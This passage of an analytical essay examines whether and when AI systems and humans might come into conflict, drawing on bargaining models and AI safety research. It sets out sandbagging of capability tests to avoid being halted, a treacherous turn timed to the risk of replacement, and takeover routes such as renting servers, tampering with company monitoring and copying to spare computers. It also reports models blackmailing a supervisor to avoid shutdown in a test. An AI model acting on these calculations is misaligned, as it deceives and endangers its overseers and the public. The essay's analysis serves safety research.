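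This happens because a fairly caring machine gives humans an excellent deal while it is weak, so they have more to lose when it becomes strong. These percentages are shares of the combinations of assumed values, not probabilities, and the care figures again depend on the units. But the example suggests that people might be most tempted to stop when their machines were treating them very well.

### A reason to look less capable

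Humans also have to know when to halt a machine. Mohseni argues that a rule of halting any system that tests show to be highly capable would defeat itself, because capable machines would have reason to hide their ability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a capable machine gains 100 if people let it continue and nothing if they halt it. It loses 5 by hiding its ability, and testers catch half of the machines that hide. A machine that hides then gains 45 on average, while one that performs honestly gains nothing. Honesty would be the better choice only if testers caught more than 95% of the machines that hid.

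An aligned machine faces the same choice if it also gains from continuing, so in the model every highly capable machine hides its capability, whatever its goals. People who caught a machine doing this would therefore learn that it was capable, but not that it was misaligned. The result holds only if highly capable machines are fairly rare, since people would otherwise stop trusting low scores. The behaviour is already possible. Mohseni cites research in which people got language models to deliberately do badly on capability tests.

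In this result, "aligned" means only that people would benefit if the machine continued, and that the machine may give some weight to that benefit. A machine that cared enough about being honest with its testers would show them what it could do, because it would then lose more by hiding than it gained.

Mohseni advises against deciding whether to halt machines based on their capability alone. If people let capable machines continue when their goals were good, aligned machines would have a reason to be open about their abilities. This policy would require a test of goals that a clever misaligned machine couldn't pass by pretending, and a machine that could cheat on a test of its abilities might well cheat on that one too.

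### Who would do it?

The analysis so far has treated humanity as one party, but some people profit from the machines and would lose by stopping them. In the two-round case, humans get 1.12 from war and at most 1.08 from peace. Suppose the owners of AI companies would receive a fifth of the human total in peacetime, but only a tenth of it after a war against their own machines. They would get 0.112 from war and at most 0.216 from peace, while everybody else would get 1.008 from war and at most 0.864 from peace. If the owners have enough influence, humans won't act, even though humanity as a whole would gain from war.

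The others gain 0.144 from war and the owners lose only 0.104, so the others could in principle pay the owners to agree. But the owners would have to trust them to pay after the machines were gone. Powell describes a similar problem inside states. A government may start a war that is bad for the country as a whole, because winning would help it stay in power and its opponents can't credibly promise to make peace equally rewarding. So division could lead humans to attack when they shouldn't, as well as stop them from attacking when they should.

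The people best able to stop the machines might be among the last to want to. In Mohseni's model of trade, the elite that controls what the machine depends on does well for longer than everybody else. This is because Mohseni assumes that the elite bargains better and would lose less if talks failed. If everybody else had the same advantages, they would also still be doing well when the machine was half independent.

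The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's reasoning to rival states and argues that there is a significant risk of war before one of them develops superintelligence. A country that expected its rival to develop it first might bomb the rival's data centres. That would be a war among humans, but it could delay the machines as effectively as an attack on them. The same fear makes a halt harder to arrange, because a country that stopped alone might only let its rival get ahead.

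Even united humans might wait too long because they weren't sure what the machines wanted. Powell describes how Britain and France made larger and larger concessions to Hitler in the 1930s while they were uncertain how much would satisfy him. After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, a senior British official accepted that this might be the first step in an eastward expansion, but didn't think it had to be. A few days before the war began, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, could no longer see "any way of accommodating him". Learning more had made Britain more willing to fight. People who suspected that a machine was misaligned might also wait until they were sure, and by then their chance of winning might be so low that they would do better to accept whatever the machine offered.

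## Would the machines move early or wait until they were sure to win?

If machines are catching up with humans, humans have a reason to fight soon, and a misaligned machine seems to have an equally good reason to wait. It could do as people asked for years and turn on them only when they could no longer stop it, in which case conflict would start late and without warning.

However, a machine that waits may lose its chance to win, because its developers may first retrain it or replace it with a machine that has different goals. A machine that expected this might act even while its chance of winning was poor, and conflict would then start early.

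### The treacherous turn

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that a misaligned machine would wait. It would cooperate while it was weak, and cooperate better as it got smarter, then strike without provocation once it was strong enough. He called this the treacherous turn. He thought experience would mislead people about it, because "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous". Years of machines causing less and less trouble would make people confident just before the pattern reversed.

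Good behaviour might prove little about a machine's goals. In an example with invented numbers, developers think a new machine is 60% likely to have good goals, 20% likely to have bad goals and act on them at once, and 20% likely to have bad goals and the patience to hide them. A long run of good behaviour rules out the impatient kind but can't distinguish between the other two. The developers' confidence that the machine has good goals therefore rises from 60% to 75% and stays there, however many more tests it passes. They would need another kind of evidence to become more confident, such as signs of the machine's goals in its inner workings.

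A machine can turn against people without years of pretence. *Treacherous Turn*, a page on the Alignment Forum, points out that a weak machine may prefer to trade with people, and stop when it can get more by other means. Bostrom gives the example of a machine whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. It pleases the sponsor by working well, until it is intelligent enough to see that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. Nobody could have found a plot before then because the machine hadn't formed one.

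A machine would wait only if it valued the distant future, and as Grace pointed out, many goals are short-term. It would also have to stick to its plan the whole time, which is hard if people keep retraining it.

### What waiting costs

Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of overpowering humans now and a 90% chance if it waits, and that failure and replacement are both worth nothing to it. (These numbers are also invented.) Waiting is then better unless the chance of replacement in the meantime is above about 89%. If its chance of success now is 30%, the threshold falls to about 67%. In general, the threshold is

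1 − (chance of success now ÷ chance of success later).

Retraining counts as replacement here if it changes the machine's goals. Discovery also counts if people would switch the machine off once they learned its goals.

These thresholds look high, but AI companies routinely retire their models within a few years, so a model that had to wait that long might well face a risk that exceeds them.

A machine that can reconsider every year has to compare how fast its chance of success is growing with how likely it is to be replaced within the year. If its chance of success doubles every year, it does better to wait as long as the yearly risk of replacement is below 50%. If another year would raise its chance only from 80% to 90%, any risk above 11% makes acting now the better choice. A machine that has stopped improving has no reason to wait, even if it is still weak.

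Many of today's systems are closer to that last case than to Bostrom's. He pictured a single machine that grows smarter, but companies make much of their progress by training new models, and the old ones stay roughly the same. An old model might gain some power if people trusted it with more work, but otherwise its successor would have the 90% chance.

Being replaced wouldn't matter to a machine whose successor shared its goals, as Bostrom recognized. Even a small chance of such a successor can be enough to make a machine wait. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of success now and would have a 90% chance later, but is 95% likely to be replaced before then. Counting only its own later attempt, waiting gives it a 4.5% chance of success. But if there is a one in ten chance that its replacement would have the same goals and the same 90% chance of success, waiting gives those goals about a 13%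 chance, which is better than acting now.

*Making deals with early schemers* (2025), by Julian Stastny and two colleagues at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, gives reasons why a machine shouldn't count on its successor to pursue its goals. A machine that cares about what happens to itself gains nothing from a successor that is equally self-interested. If many different goals would have performed equally well in training, two misaligned machines are unlikely to end up with the same one. Developers could also change the training data between generations to make a match less likely. The old machine might try to give its successor the right goals, but its own developers had just failed at the same task while working openly and with far better feedback.

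Rival machines, as well as humans, could end a machine's chances. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, imagines two machines that could each take over the world if they prepared for long enough. The longer one prepares, the more likely the other is to move first. In the example with a 30% chance now and 90% later, if five rivals were each 20% likely to move first and prevent the machine from succeeding, waiting would give it a slightly lower chance than acting at once. As each machine becomes readier to act, the others also have less reason to wait.

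Sotala describes a scenario called "the wars of the desperate AIs", in which many developers build misaligned machines of modest ability. Each machine knows that moving early will probably fail, but expects to do even worse if it waits until a more capable rival appears. Some might only be trying to become able to resist a stronger machine's takeover. Humans eventually contain them all, but only after catastrophic damage, which Sotala defines as at least ten million deaths. The disorder could also make it harder for humans to contain the next machine.

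### When cooperation is good enough

A machine could also keep cooperating permanently. For example, it might value a successful move against humans at 1, a failed one at 0, and a working life that ends in peaceful retirement at 0.2. With a 10% chance of success, it has no reason to move, even if it is certain that its developers will retire it. With a 30% chance, it has a reason unless people can make working until retirement worth more than 0.3 to it. With a 90% chance, they would have to make that worth more than 0.9.

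Failure may also be worse for the machine than getting nothing. For instance, people might give a well-behaved machine some of what it wanted but make sure that a defeated one got the opposite. If success is worth 1 and failure is worth −0.2, an attempt with a 10% chance of success is worth −0.08, so the machine holds back even if it gets nothing from cooperating. An attempt with a 90% chance is still worth 0.88, so a penalty of that size deters weak machines but has almost no effect on strong ones.

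In a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith compares the machine's choice to that of an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, but she would have to move abroad and live under another name. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money on those terms, how much she minds lying and stealing, how bad getting caught would be, and how happy she is in her job. Societies discourage theft by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong, and neither method has to be perfect. Carlsmith thinks developers could likewise combine limits on what a machine can do with goals that are only roughly right.

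His earlier essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, argues that the classic case for worrying about AI depends heavily on the assumption that machines could take over very easily and in many different ways. Such a machine can ignore the consequences of failure. If it objects to one method, it can choose another. A machine with a chance of success well below 100% has to weigh everything the employee weighs.

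One reader who commented on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* accepted this but guessed that misaligned machines would see almost no value in even their best peaceful option, because their goals would have almost nothing in common with ours. If so, only the fear of failure would hold them back. But Thompson's paper-clip machine shared none of our goals either, and it could still gain by buying our zinc.

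### The confrontation question

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, asks when a self-interested machine would seize control instead of staying cooperative. In his model, the machine earns a fixed reward in every period it runs. If it cooperates, there is a chance p in each period that humans will shut it down for good. If it confronts them, it loses an amount C once and misses that period's reward, but nobody can shut it down afterward. Its patience, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much it values a reward next period compared with the same reward now.

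If the reward is 1 per period, cooperating is worth

1 / (1 − γ(1 − p)),

and confronting is worth

γ / (1 − γ) − C.

With γ at 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per period, cooperating is worth about 50 periods' reward and confronting is worth 99 minus the machine's losses from the conflict. The machine therefore confronts humans if those losses are less than about 49 periods' reward. With γ at 0.9 and a 10% chance of shutdown, the threshold falls to about 3.7. With γ at 0.5, the machine never confronts humans, even if the conflict would cause it no losses, because it gives too little weight to future reward.

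Saklakov then lets humans respond. They can trust the machine or pre-empt it by shutting it down, while the machine can cooperate or fight. Each cell shows the humans' payoff first, then the machine's.

| | Machine cooperates | Machine fights |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans trust** | High, high | Very low, value of a successful takeover |
| **Humans pre-empt** | Moderate, 0 | Low, low |

If the machine would lose by confronting humans who trusted it, trust and cooperation can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither side would gain by changing its choice alone. Mutual attack can be an equilibrium too, so peace is possible but not guaranteed, as in the stag hunt. If the machine would gain by confronting them, or merely break even, Saklakov concludes that there is no stable peace, because humans would see the danger and strike first. (At exactly break-even, neither side would gain by changing its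 choice, so peace would still be an equilibrium, though a fragile one.)

Much of this follows from his assumptions. He assumes that a takeover always succeeds, which fits overwhelming superiority much better than near parity. If a takeover can fail, and failure means shutdown, the machine needs a reasonable chance of success before it confronts anyone. With γ at 0.99, a 1% chance of shutdown and no reward given up in the attempt, it needs about a 51% chance. If the attempt means giving up ten periods' reward, it needs about 61%, so a machine with a 10% chance would cooperate in either case.

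The machine's only motive in the model is to avoid being shut down, and Saklakov keeps that risk the same even when humans trust it. If humans never shut down a machine they trusted, it would always lose by fighting. Lowering the risk can also be enough to prevent a conflict. If γ is 0.99 and fighting uses up ten periods' reward, the machine has a net gain of about 39 periods' reward from confronting humans who have a 1% chance of shutting it down each period, but a net loss of about 2 if the chance is 0.1%. Humans could therefore keep the peace by almost giving up the off switch, although they would then have little protection if the machine's behaviour got worse. This wouldn't work with a machine that always wanted more resources. If taking ours doubled its reward, it would gain from an easy takeover even if humans never shut anything down.

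Saklakov's conclusion that an aligned machine never confronts humans follows directly from how he models alignment, as an enormous penalty for confrontation. He also assumes that each side knows the other's incentives, though he later argues that working out an advanced machine's incentives could be too hard for any practical computation. If humans couldn't tell whether a machine would gain by fighting, they might trust one that would or attack one that wouldn't.

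The model also can't predict when a conflict would begin. Its machine confronts humans immediately or never, because neither its chance of success nor what it would lose by fighting ever changes. Saklakov acknowledges in a footnote that the analysis would be more complex if waiting made the machine stronger, which is when a machine would have a reason to wait.

### Would clumsy attempts come first?

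Some people expect early machines to act against humans and fail, which would warn everybody. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky, who writes about risks from AI, lists this as a common objection to his argument: wouldn't we see warning signs and be able to "nip it in the bud"? If the objection is right, the first conflict would be small and humans would win it.

The usual reply is that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would recognize when an attempt would fail, and so wouldn't make it. On this view, any failed attempt that people saw would come from a machine too weak to frighten them, and the first serious attempt would succeed.

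The reply is right about machines that have something to lose, but not about all machines. A machine might have a 10% chance of success and a 95% chance of being replaced. Even if it knows it will probably fail, it does better by trying if it gets nothing from cooperating and can't rely on its successor. The forces that make conflict start early would also produce warnings.

Machines can also act early because they overestimate their chances. Suppose success is worth 1 to a machine, failure 0, and cooperation 0.2. If its true chance of success is 5%, it does better by cooperating, but it will act if it mistakenly puts that chance at 25%. Nineteen times out of twenty, humans would survive the attempt and learn from it. Relying on such failures as warnings would still be dangerous, because if ten such machines made the same mistake before anybody reacted, and their chances were independent,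 there would be about a 40% chance that at least one succeeded.

Humans would also have to draw the right lesson from a failed attempt. Developers might retrain the machine until it stopped making attempts that fail. This could give it better goals or just make it better at judging its chances, and for a while developers couldn't tell which had happened. If retraining often improved only the machines' judgment, the failed attempts that warn humans would stop while the danger remained.

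The If Anyone Builds It page *Will there be warning shots?* argues that warnings are unlikely to be clear, and that there are already plenty for those who know where to look. It compares our situation to that of alchemists who watch their colleagues go mad without realizing that mercury is the poison. Its examples include a model that hacked its way to victory in a security contest. People can read such a case as a small rebellion or a software fault, and those who profit from the machines have a reason to prefer the second reading. The page also says that any clearer warnings will help much more if people have prepared for them. That seems right, because an alarmed public with no plan might do nothing useful, or might attack a machine that had been willing to cooperate.

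### Paying machines to own up

A misaligned machine that is too weak to win and expects to be replaced has poor prospects, so Redwood Research proposes that humans offer it a deal. The proposal is for "early schemers", machines that strategically work against their developers but have at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future, either themselves or through a successor.

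Its story is set in March 2028, when an AI company has a misaligned model that does nearly all its software engineering. The model would like to take over but knows it can't. It mostly does its job, occasionally sabotages safety research, and never rebels. In December the company replaces it with a stronger misaligned model, which eventually leads to an AI takeover. The first model probably loses along with the humans.

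Under a deal, the first model would show its developers that it was misaligned, stop sabotaging their work, and tell them about security weaknesses it knew of. In return, the developers would give money to a foundation that served the model's interests. The foundation would hold most of the money until people had better tools for checking whether the model had kept the deal.

Both sides could gain from a deal, as another example with invented numbers shows. Without a deal, humans have a 50% chance of keeping control of the future, a later machine has a 49% chance of taking it, and the early machine has a 1% chance. With the early machine's help, the humans' chance rises to 80%, and they promise it 5% of everything if they succeed. If they keep that promise, the early machine's expected share rises from 1% to 4%, and the humans' from 50% to 76%. The machine does better by accepting as long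 as it thinks humans are more than 25% likely to keep the promise.

A machine with a 30% chance of winning would need a promise of more than 37.5% of everything to accept a deal, and more than 75% if it thought there was only a 50% chance that people would keep the promise. Machines too weak to be the main danger would therefore accept the smallest shares. A machine whose wants were easy to satisfy would accept much less than these figures.

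Redwood compares the early machine to someone in a besieged city who is thinking of betraying it in the hope that the conquering army will reward him. Such betrayals have sometimes ended badly for the traitor. Humans have one large advantage over a later machine: they already exist, so the early machine can negotiate with them, while it can only guess what a later machine would do for it.

Redwood thinks the main obstacle is that machines may not believe human promises. An AI system can't sue over a broken contract. By default it will also forget a negotiation that the company remembers, so it could admit to being misaligned and get nothing except retraining. People regularly tell AI systems false things in prompts and safety experiments, so a machine might reasonably suspect that an offer of payment was another test. The foundation would partly address this, because its trustees' job would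 be to look after the machine's interests. Redwood also suggests rules about when developers may lie to AI systems, and small deals that developers visibly honour now, so that later machines would have a record to judge developers by.

Humans would also have reason to doubt the machines. A machine that had done nothing wrong might claim to be misaligned to get paid, and sceptics might not believe a machine that was telling the truth. A comment under *Making deals with early schemers* suggests paying something for an admission and more for compelling evidence. Nobody could immediately check a machine's promise not to attempt a takeover, though a machine promised a share of a future run by humans would have some reason to keep its word.

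*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* is more hopeful about the problem of trust. It recommends considering deals that both sides can complete soon, such as an immediate reward for evidence that people can check at once. But it also argues that a company can't commit the resources of future humanity, and that most people alive today might not agree to such a commitment if asked. One reader added that governments that took the risk seriously would object very strongly to private citizens who knowingly negotiated with a misaligned machine.

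There may also be little time to make a deal. While developers can fully control a machine, they get what they need from it without offering anything in return. Once it can probably win, they may have nothing to offer that it couldn't take. If machines jumped straight from the first stage to the second, there might never be a time when developers both needed a deal and could offer enough to get one.

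## How large an advantage would be needed, and how long would the sides stay close?

How long the two sides have to make a deal or fight depends on how far ahead the machines must get before they can win, and how quickly they get there. They wouldn't need overwhelming superiority. Armies sometimes beat opponents as strong as themselves, and machines near parity with humans would win in many cases.

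### Three hundred million copies

In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Karnofsky argues that machines no smarter than people could kill, enslave or confine all of us, because there could be so many of them. He imagines that around 2036 somebody builds a system that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do. Developing such a system takes far more computing than running it, so its developer could run many copies.

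Karnofsky adapts his figures from a report by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. Training the system takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The amount of computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years), or about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than a hundred times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and between 5 and 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one, so he thinks their number could quickly reach billions.

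The result depends on how cheap a copy is to run. Karnofsky assumed a tenth of the report's central estimate, and at the central estimate the same calculation gives 30 million copies, which is still larger than any army. Today's agents are not especially cheap. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of them a day in October 2026, at list prices. (One researcher may be running many agents at once, so this isn't the price of one artificial colleague.)

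A more important assumption is that the machines all work together. Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" humans keep building systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity, then considers who would win. His estimate therefore doesn't measure how likely such a war is.

Karnofsky argues that humans might be unable to stop the machines by switching off their servers, because the machines would first get themselves a headquarters, meaning property where they could run safely. They might pay people to rent servers for them, threaten officials, or tamper with a company's monitoring to hide what its machines were really doing. Once the headquarters had weapons and human allies, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. Running only a few machines wouldn't remove the danger either, because a single escaped system could copy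 itself onto the world's many spare computers.

Each of these plans would take time and could fail if somebody noticed. Karnofsky admits that they are speculative, but argues that there are so many that one would probably work.

### A small edge, many times over

*AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* argues that an even smaller advantage would be enough. A machine would only need to be slightly but consistently better at making decisions than any group of humans opposing it, because small gains compound. The paper's example is a team game, loosely based on the video game Dota 2, in which average players are rated 2,000 to 2,500 and the best about 14,000. Suppose every extra 1,500 points triples the odds that a player's team wins. If one of the best players joins an otherwise even match between average players, the odds become about 6,561 to 1 in favor of that player's team.

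But that is a large edge, equal to the gap between an average player and the best in the world. By the same rule, an edge of 150 points would raise the chance of winning from 50% to only about 53%.

A small edge can be decisive if the two sides compete often enough. In an example with invented numbers, humans and machines start with 20 counters each and play for one counter at a time until one side has all 40. If the machines win 55% of the rounds, they end up with all the counters about 98% of the time, compared with 55% if both sides staked everything on a single round. If the machines started with only 2 of the 40 counters and played for one at a time, they would still take everything about a third of the time.

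The argument therefore fits a long competition for money and influence better than a war, where much may depend on one or two battles. It also assumes that humans keep playing by the same rules while they lose. People who still had 30 of the 40 counters might notice the trend and shut the machine down.

The stronger side doesn't always win, either, and a draw in a conflict would leave both sides standing. The writer Magnus Vinding, who argues in *When Machines Improve Machines* against a sudden leap in machine ability, gives the example of the chess program AlphaZero. It was clearly stronger than the version of its rival Stockfish that it played, but won only 28 of their hundred games and drew the other 72.

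The essay on the unbeatable opponent also defines intelligence as the ability to choose what happens despite opposition. By that definition, a machine more intelligent than all humans together must win, which is the circularity Andrew complained of in Warwick. In practice, a machine that makes good decisions still needs electricity to win.

### Who would run the power stations?

People mine the metals, make the chips and repair the power lines that machines need. A machine that killed everyone tomorrow would stop working soon afterwards. So machines could become able to do terrible damage well before they could survive a victory, which would require something close to full independence in Mohseni's sense.

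A machine's need for human workers protects humanity less than it seems to. The machine could spare the people it needed and pay or threaten them to keep working, as human conquerors have often done. It might also have a goal it could finish before the power failed, in which case it would have no reason to care what happened next.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) tells a story in which the dependence ends. Robots can do almost any human job by 2027, and by 2029 companies have enough of them in mines and factories to keep producing more without outside help. Civil wars between the companies and their governments follow. The dates are not a forecast, but the gap between them is useful, because a company can have robots that do a miner's job and still lack a mine, a smelter and a chip factory.

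Greater intelligence may shorten that gap only to a limited extent. Vinding points out that if everybody woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would drive no faster and power stations would produce no more energy. He adds that most of our engines and energy technology already reach 15 to 40% of the maximum efficiency that physics allows, so nobody can double their efficiency more than a couple of times. Machines that needed much more power would have to build more power stations.

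The AIs would also need some way to use force. Karnofsky compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down our civilization using only the internet. Such people could hire helpers on Earth and operate drones and robots remotely. That would be difficult now, but it gets easier as armies and companies connect more machines to the internet.

Humans would have AI too. Karnofsky dismisses the hope for a balance of power because he thinks what matters is the total strength of AIs against humans. He is right if all the AIs are on one side. But if a tenth of his 300 million copies rebelled, humans would have the other 270 million to help them, which is the kind of alliance Andrew had in mind. It would be hard to tell which copies were loyal, and if people couldn't, they might have to switch off all 300 million, including the ones defending them.

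The advantage machines would need therefore depends on what they are trying to do. They could do serious harm while weaker than humanity, and might seize control when the two sides were about equally strong if they were united and lucky. To keep control, they would need either robots that could maintain everything or people who would do it for them.

### One leap or many steps

How long the sides stay close depends partly on how AI improves. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this question at length in 2008 on a blog they shared. Yudkowsky expected that a single system able to improve itself might leave everyone else behind in weeks or even hours. Hanson expected many firms to make many small improvements and to sell or copy them, so that no one system would get so far ahead.

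The AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed with Hanson about the leap but still expected rapid change. In his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", he argued that before anyone builds an extraordinarily capable machine, a slightly worse one will already be transforming the economy. He expected the world's output to double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. This is slow only compared with Yudkowsky's view, since output now takes more than twenty years to double.

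Vinding is more sceptical about any explosion. He quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who observed in 2010 that Intel already used its chips to design better chips, and that its growth had slowed as it got larger. If a million times as many agents suddenly began working on better software, Vinding argues, they would soon run short of hardware and energy, and would have to go back to growing the whole economy. This is a good argument against a sudden explosion in output, but a weaker one against a sudden military advantage, because a machine that had learned to break into any computer could do a lot of harm without any economic growth.

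If a leap does come, the two sides might be closely matched for only weeks. There would be hardly any time to bargain, and humans who wanted a good chance of winning a fight would have to start it before the leap, while the machines still looked weak. They would also have more reason to start one than if power shifted gradually. After the leap, any fight would be short. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Cotra, who now works at the AI-testing nonprofit METR, told the public in November 2026 that she expected systems emerging from a loop of self-improvement to "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict".

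Gradual progress across many systems would leave time for small conflicts. Some machines would act against humans and fail, others might accept deals, and people would learn from both. This would make conflict more likely to start early and a single decisive war less likely.

But gradual progress could also end without any battle. In another essay, "What failure looks like", published in 2019, Christiano described people handing more and more decisions to systems that pursue whatever is easy to measure. A company's reported profits go up, for example, while its real value to anybody doesn't. People slowly lose the ability to understand or correct these systems, and there is no day on which anyone could say that the machines took over. (The essay also describes a more violent ending, in which systems that have learned to seek influence all stop cooperating during some crisis.)

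Critch and Tsimerman imagine something similar in farming. Robots become the main producers and consumers, and solar panels earn more than crops, so landowners cover the fields with panels. Food runs short, and humans have too few votes and too little money to change anything. Some finally turn to violence, and the machines easily defeat them. Conflict in this story begins only after humans have lost nearly everything through competition and indifference, so even people who expect a long period of near parity need not expect an early war.

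### How fast are the machines improving?

The best-known measure of the pace of AI progress is METR's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that an AI agent is expected to complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. The tasks are mostly software tasks. When Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and their colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of frontier models had been doubling about every seven months since 2019.

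The time horizon has doubled faster since then. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated a doubling time of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for the first part of 2025. In its January post "Time Horizon 1.1", METR (2026) used a revised set of tasks and newer models, and estimated 89 days for the period since 2024.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, the doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal multiples also don't represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute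 tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Suppose near parity begins when machines are a tenth as strong as humanity and ends when they are ten times as strong. That hundredfold change takes about 6.6 doublings. If strength doubled every 89 days, near parity would last about 19 months. If it doubled every 207 days, which is close to the older seven-month rate, near parity would last about 45 months. Small changes in the rate would also add up. If the first doubling took 89 days and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, near parity would last about 15 months. If each took 10% more, it would last about 26 months.

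However, task length is not the same as strength in a conflict, and nobody has measured how the two are related. If strength doubled only when task length quadrupled, the 19 months would become 39, and the 45 months would become seven and a half years. Strength could also increase suddenly if a machine found a flaw in software that every army used.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

All these durations would shrink if AI were speeding up AI research. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in "We Must Pace the Frontier" that this was starting to happen across the industry. Naam disagreed the same month in "Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?", where he read OpenAI's figures for real research tasks as flat. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, gave the doubters some support, because progress on it had sped up in 2024 but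 was no longer accelerating. Epoch reported in a data insight that month that the best score had grown by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with the roughly 15 points a year it had earlier reported for the period after April 2024.

Newer evidence favours Amodei, at least for one company. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The researchers concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they wouldn't be surprised if the true rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one, and they tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. They were confident that faster growth in training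 compute didn't explain it.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* how Epoch's steady trend and METR's doubling can both be right. METR saw scores for models that Anthropic hadn't released, and the case for a change of pace is much weaker without those scores.

There are still reasons for caution. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look better than it is. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. The researchers saw no sign of a bottleneck that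 would stop progress within a year, which counts against Vinding's view for now. But they weren't confident about this, and they changed their minds about possible bottlenecks several times during the project.

OpenAI also estimates that between March and October 2026, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its agents completed by themselves rose from 23% to 46%, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing some of the code for running models.

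That is hard to call flat, and Naam now makes a different argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He says real work is much messier than benchmark tasks, and that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overestimate what AI can do. At 80% reliability rather than 50%, the length of the real tasks that OpenAI's agents could handle grew far more slowly from June to October than those forecasts implied.

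METR's latest tests show the same pattern. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's staff, who judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). However, the models kept improving quickly at work that a computer can check.

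Machines improve fastest at tasks like breaking into a computer, where an attempt clearly succeeds or fails. Running a war is more like the work they are still bad at, because nobody can practise it thousands of times and the enemy keeps adapting. Machines might therefore become able to do serious harm some years before they could plan and win a war.

Some of the leading experts in the field expect much less time than that. Christiano, who argued in 2018 that progress would be gradual and now sits on OpenAI's board, said in November, speaking for himself, that there was a reasonable chance that a disaster within six months would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones calls this view an outlier and says that most people who worry about such risks still think they are a few years away. His warning is consistent with his earlier view, since gradual progress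 could already be nearly complete.

Near parity could also last longer than progress in software suggests. It begins when machines can do serious harm, which may take only code, and it can't end while they still need people to keep the power on. Faster AI research would make it start sooner, but how soon it ends depends on how fast somebody can build the robots, mines and factories the machines need, unless they find enough people willing to work for them.

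## Has anything like this conflict begun?

Machines may be able to do serious harm well before they could win a war, so if conflict starts early, signs of it should appear while humans are still far stronger. Researchers have looked for such signs by giving AI systems a task and then a reason to expect a shutdown. In July 2026, three organizations also found signs by accident when they discovered that AI systems being tested had targeted computers and people outside the test.

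### Blackmail in a made-up company

The best-known experiment is "Agentic Misalignment", which Lynch and colleagues published with Anthropic in June 2025. They let AI systems read and send email at a fictional company. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes the case that drew attention. Claude 4 read emails showing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

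Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models from several companies, and in one version of the test Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose blackmail 96% of the time. The researchers said that they knew of no such behaviour in real use, and that they had deliberately left the models few other options. In a further test, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was a test, which suggests that it was not simply playing along with an obviously staged scenario.

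Newer attempts have found much less blackmail. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran the scenario along with another in which a system could leak confidential files to a competitor. Every model clearly refused to leak the files. In the blackmail scenario, the models either refused or ran out of space while apparently about to refuse. The paper still calls for harder and less public scenarios, which seems right, because the blackmail scenario had been online for a year and a model may have learned the expected answer from it.

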